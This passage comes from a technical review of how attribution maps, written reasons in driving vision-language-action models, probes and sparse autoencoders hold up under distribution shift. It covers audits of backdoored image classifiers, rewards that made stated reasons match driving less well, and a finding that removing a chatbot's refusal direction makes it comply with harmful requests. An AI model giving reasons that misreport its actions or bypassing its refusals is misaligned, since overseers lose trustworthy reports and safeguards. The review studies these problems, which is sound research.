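| CUB birds (familiar) | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Other North American birds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Everyday non-animal pictures | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Distorted CUB birds | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The earlier method's insertion score fell by 28% on other birds and 57% on non-animal pictures, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the explanations got worse. But the deletion scores didn't get worse, and on other birds they improved by more than a third. A simpler reading of both results is that the network was less confident. Networks often give lower probabilities on unfamiliar pictures, and both scores are averages of those probabilities. If a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on a familiar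 bird and 0.5 on an unfamiliar one, the insertion score will usually be lower for the second bird even if the explanation is equally good. Dividing each score by the probability for the full picture would help separate the two effects.

The new method helps a little on other North American birds, where it keeps 75% of its score on familiar birds, against 72% for the earlier method. In a second experiment, with the object detector GroundingDINO, it improved insertion in all eight comparisons but made deletion worse in seven of them. On the detector's familiar pictures, insertion improved from 0.351 to 0.373, while deletion worsened from 0.073 to 0.126. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The claim that the method produces more robust explanations is therefore much weaker for detection than for classification.

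### When a heat map should change

The studies above mostly treat a changed or weaker map as a failing of the explanation. Kiourti and colleagues, also writing in December 2025, object to this assumption. The usual stability test takes pictures close to the original and penalises the attribution method for the largest change in its map. But a network may respond very differently to two nearly identical pictures, and then a faithful map has to change as well, so the test counts the network's fragility as a fault of the attribution method. In one of their examples, random noise of up to ±0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered pictures, and noise of up to ±0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

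Their proposal takes the output into account. Write F_y(x) for the network's raw score for its predicted class and g(x) for the attribution. An altered picture x̃ counts as similar to x only if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ.

The stability score, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖ over pictures x̃ similar to the original x. The method finds these pictures by training a small image generator separately for each original, which takes about 46 seconds for a tiny photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

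Kiourti and colleagues then compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. On the chest X-rays, for example, the networks had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but the older test did not. On small photographs, the older test ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. On the X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, third for the well-trained network but last for the badly trained one. This supports the claim that OSR measures the attribution method more than the network, although the study compared only one pair of networks per dataset.

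A network can also reach the same output for different reasons, and then the map should change even though the output doesn't. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two inputs, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the old data x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The inputs (0.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.2) both give 1.8, but the first output comes mostly from x₂ and the second mostly from x₁. A stability score based only on the output would penalise a correct attribution here. OSR partly avoids this by also requiring the pictures to be similar, but that means it can't be applied directly to a summer road and the same road under snow, which don't look alike.

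Stability also conflicted with fidelity in their results. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients was less stable and had higher fidelity. An engineer who chose a method for its stable maps could learn little about the network from them.

### Looking for planted defects

Heat maps would be more useful if they revealed in advance that a network was going to fail when conditions changed. In the most direct test of this, Denain and Steinhardt (*Auditing Visualizations*, 2022) planted defects in image classifiers and checked whether visualisation methods exposed them.

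They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks differed only in their random starting point. They then assembled 24 abnormal ones. Ten of these had unusual training that, in most cases, visibly lowered their ordinary accuracy, such as training on very noisy pictures. The other 14 had subtle defects:

- Six had a backdoor, meaning that a small pattern of pixels made them give a wrong answer.
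- Four had learned from pictures with the number of the correct class printed in the corner, on between 10% and 100% of the pictures.
- Three had never seen any pictures of one class (backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels).
- One had learned from pictures with blurred faces.

The test compares a suspect network's heat map z with the normal networks' maps z₁ to z₁₂ for the same picture. Its anomaly score is

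A = (average distance from z to the normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps),

where the distance is a standard measure of how different two images look to people. A method detects a suspect if the suspect's average score over 50 random test pictures is higher than that of every normal network. The methods caught the following numbers of networks:

| Method | Unusual training (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
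|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Caricatures are synthetic pictures that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to, so they aren't attributions.

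The methods did well mainly on defects that ordinary testing would also have revealed through a drop in normal accuracy. The missing class most closely resembles the case of a driving network that has never seen snow, and no method detected it in any of the three networks. With 50 random pictures from 1,000 classes, the chance that at least one showed the missing class was about 5%. The methods therefore had to detect the gap from maps of pictures of other classes, much as an engineer would have to detect the snow problem from maps of sunny roads. When Denain and Steinhardt used a different distance measure, though, two methods each detected the defect in one of the three networks.

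In a second, easier test, Denain and Steinhardt supplied 40 pictures on which the defective network behaved abnormally and 40 ordinary ones, then checked whether the anomaly score was higher for the first group. For backdoors, the four attribution methods had AUC-ROCs between 0.94 and 1. Integrated gradients had caught only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary pictures, but its maps became clearly abnormal when the pictures contained the trigger. For missing backpacks and gowns, all four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.61, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Two methods did better on spaniels, at 0.81 and 0.74, but the other two did not. An engineer who already had snowy pictures might still see nothing unusual in their heat maps.

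Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Real networks differ in much more than their starting point, which makes a defect harder to spot. Half of the backdoored networks in the tests also had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training data. Denain and Steinhardt therefore argue that a failure is strong evidence against a method, while a success is weak evidence for it. Their argument is fair for automatic comparison, but a person who studied the maps might notice a clue that a single distance misses or that averaging over 50 pictures hides. However, that person wouldn't have the tests' 12 healthy copies of the network for comparison.

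Later work on backdoors was also discouraging. Denain and Steinhardt's paper cites a 2023 benchmark by Casper and colleagues in which most attribution methods could roughly locate a trigger in an image but didn't beat a simple baseline. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which used more sophisticated backdoors, most of the seven methods tested failed to locate the trigger.

In the talk *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, Steinhardt described the experiments with planted defects as largely negative evidence on whether explanations can predict behaviour under a shift. The talk also covered a more successful approach that explains the shift instead of the network. A language model describes how two collections of data differ, which can expose a shortcut in the training data. Steinhardt's group used such a description to construct a shift that broke a shortcut and lowered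 a model's performance. In the driving case, the description might be "the verge is green in all of the training images", which an engineer could turn into a test.

### Attribution change as an alarm

An alarm during use has an easier task than a search for defects in advance, because it gets to see the new inputs. Mougan and colleagues built one for models that work on tables of data, such as a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It has the following steps:

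1. Compute attributions for familiar examples that the model didn't train on, and label each list of attributions 0.
2. Compute attributions for the new examples, and label each list 1.
3. Train a simple classifier on part of these lists to tell the 0s from the 1s.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC-ROC on the rest.

If the model uses its inputs in the same way on both sets, the classifier does no better than chance and its AUC-ROC is about 0.5. A higher value means the attributions have changed, and the classifier's weights indicate which inputs are responsible. For an income model trained on Californians in 2014, the AUC-ROC was closest to its baseline for Californians in 2018 and furthest from it for Puerto Rico. Place of birth contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico.

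Because the detector monitors attributions, it ignores changes that don't affect the model. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues shifted an input the model didn't use. A test on the inputs flagged the change, but the attributions stayed the same. For a driving network, this could prevent needless alarms when a car's bonnet changes colour. The detector also catches the swapped ranges in f(x) = x₁ + x₂, which leave the distribution of outputs unchanged.

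The attribution detector's advantage over simpler tests depends on the type of shift. When Mougan and colleagues changed only the correlation between two inputs, the detector's value had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change. A test that compares each input separately was bound to fail because it can't detect changes in how inputs relate to each other, and its correlation was 0.01. A comparison of the model's outputs reached 0.97 without any attributions. In another experiment, the new data contained a growing share of people from a racial group absent from the training data. The test on separate inputs scored 0.99 and the attribution detector scored 0.98, which is no real difference.

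The detector also can't determine whether the model is getting worse, because it has no correct answers for the new data and a model can use its inputs differently and still be correct. It gives no warning on ice that looks like wet asphalt, because the model's attributions stay the same. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave open whether the method works on images or text. The method also evaluates a whole batch of examples at once, but a car on a snowy bend needs a warning within seconds.

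### A heat-map alarm in a simulated car

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built an alarm for that situation. They used DAVE-2, a steering network designed by Nvidia, in a driving simulator. The network had learned to drive in sunshine. For every frame, their tool computes a SmoothGrad heat map from 20 noisy copies and reduces it to a single number in one of three ways:

- the average intensity of the map
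- the average change from the previous frame's map
- the error that a second network makes when it compresses and rebuilds the map, having learned to do so only on maps from sunny drives

The tool takes either the highest or the mean value in each second of driving. Stocco and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to the values from sunny laps and set the alarm threshold at the point that only 5% of them should exceed. They needed no snowy images for this, so a team could set up the same alarm before collecting any.

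The test set contained 349 failures, in which the car left the track. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The rest happened in sunshine with networks the team had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels. The alarm had to sound in a one-second window between one and three seconds before the failure. Here are the averages for two versions of the alarm and for SelfOracle, an earlier alarm that checks only whether the camera image is unusual. All three use the highest value in each second. "Caught" is the share of failures with a warning, and "correct" is the share of warnings that preceded a failure.

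| Conditions | Change between maps: caught / correct | Average intensity: caught / correct | SelfOracle: caught / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% / 30% | 90% / 39% | 87% / 23% |
| Milder rain, fog and snow | 96% / 34% | 78% / 44% | 98% / 23% |
| Damaged networks in sunshine | 100% / 69% | 100% / 82% | 74% / 48% |

The heat maps helped most with the damaged networks. In sunshine the camera image looks normal until the car is off the road, so SelfOracle has nothing to detect before then. In one case a damaged network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. The heat-map score spiked a few seconds before the car left the track, but SelfOracle responded only afterwards.

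The heat-map alarm's advantage is smaller in bad weather. In milder weather, SelfOracle caught slightly more failures but gave more false warnings. In severe weather, Stocco and colleagues report a much larger lead for the heat-map alarm on F₃, a combined score that weights missed failures heavily. They report an F₃ of 33% for SelfOracle, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Catching 87% of failures with 23% of warnings correct would normally give about 68%.

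False alarms are the main practical problem. The target is a 5% false-alarm rate for each second of sunny driving, so a car that met it exactly would give three false warnings per minute. In bad weather, about two-thirds of the warnings from the most sensitive version were false. That might be acceptable if warnings only made the car slow down a little, but a human driver would soon ignore them. Even a correct warning leaves little time, since a car at the simulator's speed of 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

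The alarm's success is also weak evidence that the heat maps explain the driving. The average intensity doesn't record where in the picture the bright spots were. As Stocco and colleagues write the formula, the average change between two maps is the difference between their average intensities, so it omits the locations too. These two scores mostly measure how sensitive the steering is to small changes in the image. That sensitivity can be a good sign of trouble even if an engineer could learn nothing true from the map about what the network was following.

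It is less clear whether such an alarm would detect a network that confidently follows the wrong thing. Stocco and colleagues didn't separate these networks from ones that had lost their skill. A network that followed tyre tracks into a farmyard might produce a sharp, steady heat map with two bright strips, much like its map of a clearly marked road. An alarm that responds to scattered or flickering maps could then fail to go off.

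## Driving models that state their reasons

A sentence such as "following the tracks of the car ahead" could show that a network is following tyre tracks rather than the lane, which a heat map can't do, provided the sentence correctly describes what the network is doing. Many recent driving models produce such sentences. They build on vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text. A model that also outputs a movement is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In driving, the movement is usually a trajectory, a list of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds.

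### What connects the reason to the action

Let x be the camera images and the car's recent motion, r the stated reason and a the action. The simplest design computes both from the same input:

r = g(x) and a = f(x).

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that the part of the OmniDrive model that plans the trajectory doesn't receive the text. In a model that works roughly this way, the stated reason and the action may still agree on familiar roads because both parts learned from the same drives. In snow, the planner might follow the tyre tracks while the part that writes the reasons, which learned from ordinary roads, still produces "keeping to the lane".

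In a second design, the model writes its reasoning first and then plans a trajectory with that text available:

r ~ p(r | x), then a ~ p(a | r, x).

In NVIDIA's model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model writes a short explanation, and a second network then turns random noise into a trajectory over several steps. At each step, the second network can use the language model's internal states for the images, the recent motion and the explanation. The text can therefore influence the trajectory, but the second network could also learn to ignore the text because it still has the images, in which case this design would be no better than the first.

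A third design compares the current scene with known situations. RAG-Driver, which outputs a justification with its control signal, looks up similar recorded drives, and according to *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) this improves its explanations. If all of those recordings show dry roads, the closest match to a snowy road will be a dry one, and the explanation from that drive may not fit. Other systems compute c = C(z), where z is the network's internal description of the scene and c holds a score for each known situation, and then choose the action from c alone. The decision therefore can't bypass the comparison, but the system has to describe every snowy scene in terms of situations that somebody listed beforehand.

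### Plausible answers to a black picture

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's stated reasons come from the scene at all, a more basic question than whether they match its actions. Its test, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 moments of recorded driving, such as how another vehicle is moving or which actions would risk a collision. Twelve VLMs answered them with the original images, with 15 kinds of artificial damage to the images (including snow, fog and a splashed lens), and with completely black images.

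Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers from 0 to 100, partly on the quality of the explanation. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. Someone who read only the answers would have been unlikely to notice that the model had been given black images.

These scores partly reflect the questions and the grader. "Don't accelerate suddenly or change lanes" is a good answer to most questions about collisions, whatever is in the picture. Multiple-choice questions are a stricter test. Here are the shares of correct answers to questions about how another road user was moving, with three options each:

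| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, small version | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, large version | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean images. Guessing would give about 33%, so the first four models did much better than chance with only black images to go on. The questions helped them by stating which camera had recorded the object and where it was in the picture. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly the same with black images as with clean ones, and Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. The last two models fell below chance, possibly because they sometimes declined to answer, which is the right response to a black picture.

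The snow in DriveBench is random noise blurred to look like falling flakes. It leaves the lane markings in place, so it resembles a snow shower more than a snow-covered road. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the snow in the question, accuracy fell by between 8 and 32 percentage points for six of nine models and hardly changed for the other three. Some answers to questions that mentioned the image damage included a statement that the picture was too poor to judge. Xie and colleagues conclude that models can recognise bad images but rarely mention the problem unprompted. A driving model's confident explanation in a snowstorm is therefore not evidence that the model could see.

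All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer driving models do better on a related test. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that three of the newer models had cited in their reasons, such as a stopped truck, using an editing tool that also removed shadows and reflections. When the models ran again on the edited images, none of the new reasons cited the erased object. These reasons therefore depend on the image, at least when the image is clear and for the one object that the model identified as important.

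### Scoring agreement between reason and trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* measures agreement with a fixed rule:

1. Convert the planned trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left".
2. Extract the intended behaviour from the written reason.
3. Give a score of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the text can't be interpreted.

NVIDIA used this rule to test a small version of the model after different kinds of training. The first version learned by imitating recorded drives and written explanations. The others then received rewards for explanations that another AI model graded highly, for agreement between explanation and trajectory, or for both agreement and safety as well:

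| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

In the second row, the model's explanations improved but matched its driving less well. The grader received the picture, a reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the trajectory, so the reward did not depend on whether the explanation matched the driving. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have preferred this version to the first.

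The rise to 0.85 is progress, but the same rule provided both the reward and the test score. The rule is also coarse. If the model writes "turn right to follow the road" and then steers along tyre tracks into a farmyard on the right, it scores 1. A model can also raise its agreement by describing more accurately the trajectory it would have planned anyway, even if the reason has no effect on the driving.

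*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that models trained for accurate trajectories made some of the best predictions but were also among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit their actions. Adding a reward from a model trained to judge faithfulness made the reasons fit better but increased trajectory error by about 5%. *Commit2Drive* (2026) points out that rewards like these encourage agreement between reasons and actions but can't guarantee it.

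In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people judge whether a model's reasons agreed with its trajectories. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Without looking at the trajectory, the annotators first checked whether each reason was supported by the picture, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the reasons failed. Of those 50, 43 relied on something the picture didn't support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was in the next lane.

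In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable reasons, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their reasons. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although the sample is small and Yu and colleagues chose it for variety rather than to represent ordinary driving.

Their breakdown gives some reason to worry about snow. Reasons for following the car in front were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Reasons that cited lanes or lane markings were reliable in 44 of 82. So this model already had trouble identifying lanes in scenes that weren't chosen for snow, and snow makes that harder. Yu and colleagues also built an automatic monitor that compares the trajectory with the lane on a map, which would still work when snow covers the markings. It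 would probably catch the turn into the farmyard, because the trajectory would leave the mapped lane. But the monitor checks only whether the trajectory fits the reason. Human annotators had to check whether the reason fit the scene, and they aren't available when the car is on the road.

### Rewriting the reason

Agreement can arise without the reason influencing the trajectory, so Manalu and colleagues tested the influence directly. They kept the images the same, changed the model's written reason, and measured how far the trajectory moved. Any change of wording might move it slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

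Δ = (shift after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase).

For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. In the table below, the middle columns give Δ as a percentage of that shift. "Reversed" means another language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last column shows how often the unedited trajectory ended on the side named in the model's own reason.

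| Model and dataset | Reason reversed | Reason deleted | Went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 7% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA nearly always went the way it had stated, yet reversing the statement had less effect than deleting it. This is probably because the reason and the trajectory both come from the model's input images and driving instruction. In Alpamayo 1.5, reversing the reason moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by about 2.1 metres. Deleting the reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The text can evidently steer this model, but the model's own reason seems to add little to what the trajectory network already gets from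 the images.

The last column may understate agreement for the Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the trajectory ended, so a car that nudged left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as moving right. Yu and colleagues took the lane into account and found agreement in 74% of reliable cases for the same model, compared with 46% here. The two studies also used different scenes, so the bends probably don't explain the whole gap.

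A reversed reason is also an unusual input, because the text rarely if ever contradicted the picture during training. These experiments therefore have the same weakness as covering part of an image with a black square. A car behaves well if it ignores the sentence "the road is clear" when a pedestrian is in view, but then the sentence doesn't explain what the car does.

Other experiments support this. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models contradictory reasons for the same scene, including emergency braking and hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. If snow hides the road from a model, the car's recent motion may therefore be enough to determine the trajectory, and the car would carry on as before whatever reasons the model writes. *CausalDriveBench* calls the reasoning "ornamental", which is too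 strong for Alpamayo 1.5 given the table above. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o received false text about the car. It correctly wrote that the car was in a lane and moving straight, but its trajectory followed the false text.

### Agreement in bad weather

These agreement scores don't show what happens in snow. NVIDIA's data covers 25 countries and various kinds of weather, but its published result tables don't separate the scores by weather. Yu and colleagues chose scenes partly by weather, but they break down the reliability of the reasons only by manoeuvre and stated cause. Manalu and colleagues don't separate their results by weather either.

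*Lost in Fog* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a driving model's stated reasons hold when conditions change. Priyadershi and Frtunikj artificially damaged camera images from real drives in eight ways, including adding dense fog, and recorded the reasons and trajectories that Alpamayo-R1 produced. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the study, trajectories moved 5.3 times as far from the original when the reason changed as when it didn't. A changed reason could therefore be used as a warning that the trajectory has shifted. But the new reason may not have caused the new trajectory, because severe damage to the images could change both. Detecting a change this way also requires undamaged images to compare against, which a car in real fog doesn't have. And a model could keep the same reason and trajectory in fog when it ought to slow down.

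Written reasons have the same limit on ice as other explanations, because a reason such as "keeping distance to the car ahead" can be true even when the distance is too short.

### Scenario types in a real car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested the third design in a real car from the company Motional. The car's planner considers 146 possible trajectories and picks the one it scores as most like human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced the final scoring layer with two layers. The first assigns a probability to each of eight or ten types of scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second scores the trajectory using only those probabilities. An earlier version of the method compared the scene with particular stored examples instead of general types.

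In simulation, the modified planner's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1%. But when the network reported a scenario, it was right only 23% of the time on average. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are informative, because the planner acts on them. That is fair, but it is surprising that a planner could choose so well among 146 trajectories from a few unreliable labels. The numbers behind the labels probably carry other information too. If so, "approaching stopped vehicle" influences the choice but doesn't mean quite what its name suggests.

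A safety driver saw the probabilities on a screen during three notable events:

- **Parked cars.** The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, it set off again.
- **A traffic cone.** The car stopped beside a cone, while the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The team removed the cone and the car stopped at the same place.
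- **A cyclist.** The car always stopped safely, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more careful and started the tests at lower speeds. Later analysis found that the planner lacked the inputs to account for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. Separate safety rules had stopped the car.

The first two explanations led to predictions that the team could test on the spot, which is better evidence than a high rating from a reader. In the parked-car test, however, the original planner drove the car while the scenario classifier ran beside it, so, as in the first design, nothing forced the explanation to match the decision. The cyclist warning was useful, but the classifier was almost always wrong when it reported cyclists in its test data, so a low reading alone was weak evidence.

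Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the events to 120 people online. Half saw the car's explanation, and half saw a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. They all rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken guess on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it. But the participants never had to predict what the car would do next, and rejecting a wrong guess is easier when another answer is on the screen.

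Kenny and colleagues left a fourth event out of their results. In it, the car braked for no visible reason, and the explanation again pointed to a stopped vehicle. Further analysis traced the braking to a fault in the part that generates trajectories. The explanation still shifted people's ratings significantly, as in the other three events. The ratings therefore measure how much an explanation changes people's minds, whether or not it gives the right cause.

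All the driving took place on a closed course or a private lot, and the paper doesn't report the weather. Snow would create a difficulty that these tests didn't cover. The planner receives a list of objects and road features from a separate perception system, not the camera images themselves. If that system mistook a snowbank for a parked car, the screen would show "close to another vehicle". This would correctly explain the planner's decision, and a driver who looked out of the window could spot the mistake. If the perception system misplaced the edge of the lane, the driver would get no such hint, because none of the scenario types concerns snow, ice or missing lane markings.

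## Probes and sparse autoencoder features on new kinds of input

A probe can detect only what somebody chose in advance, like the scenario labels in Motional's car. An SAE avoids this limit because it learns its features without labels. Neither tool changes the network, so an engineer could fit one to a finished steering network in summer and hope to detect "wet road" or "pedestrian" from the activations in winter. Most tests of whether this works have used language models, where the new conditions might be another language, a disguised request or an unfamiliar type of question.

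### What each tool learns from its data

Let xᵢ be the network's activation for training example i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. A linear probe computes the score w · x + b and answers "present" if the score is above zero. A common training method, logistic regression, picks the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖².

The first term is large when scores have the wrong sign, and the second keeps the weights small.

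Suppose a steering network has one activation, x₁, that is 1 on wet asphalt and −1 on dry, and another, x₂, that is 1 under a grey sky and −1 under a clear one. In the training images, the road is wet exactly when the sky is grey, so x₁ = x₂ on every example. The first term of the probe's loss then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, and the penalty w₁² + w₂² is smallest when the two weights are equal. The probe for wet roads therefore gives half of its weight to the sky. When the sun comes out after a shower, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so their contributions cancel. If half of the training images showed wet roads, b is 0 and the score is 0, so the probe can't classify the road as wet or dry, even though the network still registers the wet asphalt as before.

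An SAE can't pick up a mistake from labels, but its objective, the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus the penalty λ‖h‖₁, is also an average over its training data. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to the activation whenever it is present, at right angles to everything else. Without a feature for this concept, the SAE has an error of a² each time. With a feature of strength h, the cost is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2. If the concept is present in a share s of the inputs, the feature saves

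s(a − λ/2)²

on average. With λ = 2, snow that adds a vector of length 5 to one image in 10,000 saves 0.0016. A faint pattern of length 2 in 1% of the images saves 0.01. An SAE with room for only one of them does better by learning the pattern. When it snows in February, the network may respond to snow as it always has, but the SAE will leave the snow vector out of its reconstruction or spread it over features with unrelated names.

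### One chatbot, two SAEs

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same small chatbot, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features, identical settings and 400 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). For one SAE the text came from the Pile, a large collection of web text, formatted to look like user instructions. For the other it came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The SAEs reproduced the following shares of the variation in the chatbot's activations:

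| SAE trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did about six percentage points worse than the one trained on matching data. Kissane and colleagues also ran a more specific test involving the "refusal direction" that earlier research had identified in chatbots. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so the model evidently uses it.

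The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature of the conversation SAE did. The conversation SAE's most important feature for this task was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text SAE's top features were active at the end of the assistant's answers, or on line breaks in text often about chemistry. An engineer with only the web-text SAE might have concluded that the chatbot had no clear internal signal for refusing.

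Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the autoencoder to have used one of its 32,768 features on them. The calculation above supports this. It also explains why the missing feature hardly affected the overall score, since refusals account for a small share of the variation even in conversations.

The SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model it was trained on. Kissane and colleagues trained another SAE on conversations, using activations from the base model, the version not yet trained as a chatbot. This SAE reproduced the chatbot's refusal direction better than the web-text SAE did, even though the web-text SAE was trained on the chatbot's own activations. They trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, and the chatbot is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect could differ with other SAEs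 or models.

### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

In a 2025 collection of research notes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether better training text would be enough to solve the problem. Their practical task was to detect from the activations of the chatbot Gemma 2 9B whether a user wanted to do harm. They used 4,046 training examples and a shifted test set of 3,850. The shifted set drew on different sources of prompts and used different jailbreaks, meaning wordings that try to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. It also contained new kinds of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

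An ordinary linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the shifted set. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 SAE features fit the training examples and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted set.

The original SAEs were trained on the chatbot's activations from general pretraining text, formatted as user prompts but without the chatbot's replies. Training them further on chat data closed about half of their gap to the linear probe. Training an SAE from scratch on chat data instead, or adding the probe's own prompts to the extra training data, made little further difference. These results support Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAEs depend on their training text, but that dependence explains only part of the failure.

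Another experiment suggests where the rest comes from. Any probe score can be split into

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂),

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. A probe that uses SAE features has no access to the last term. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on x̂ alone, and these were also significantly worse on the shifted set than probes on x. So the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, and choosing its features more cleverly could not have recovered it.

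The comparison is slightly biased towards the linear probe, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as how often they ended in brackets. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to detect the brackets. The team still concluded from this result and those of other groups that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field. They moved their effort elsewhere, but kept SAEs as a tool for finding such flaws in data.

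### A "living room" feature that only works in English

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader comparison, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. For eight of the tasks, they also built a shifted test set of 300 examples. Two sets contained harder questions about grammar and logic, three contained sentences in another language, and three changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters.

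The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples. Plain logistic regression on the full activation held up better overall under the shift. The shift did not cause all of that lead, because SAE probes also had no consistent advantage on ordinary test data.

One of the tasks was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, automatically labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC-ROC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. A feature would get this score if it were active on 28% of the sentences that mentioned living rooms and on none of the others. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at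 all to the French one.

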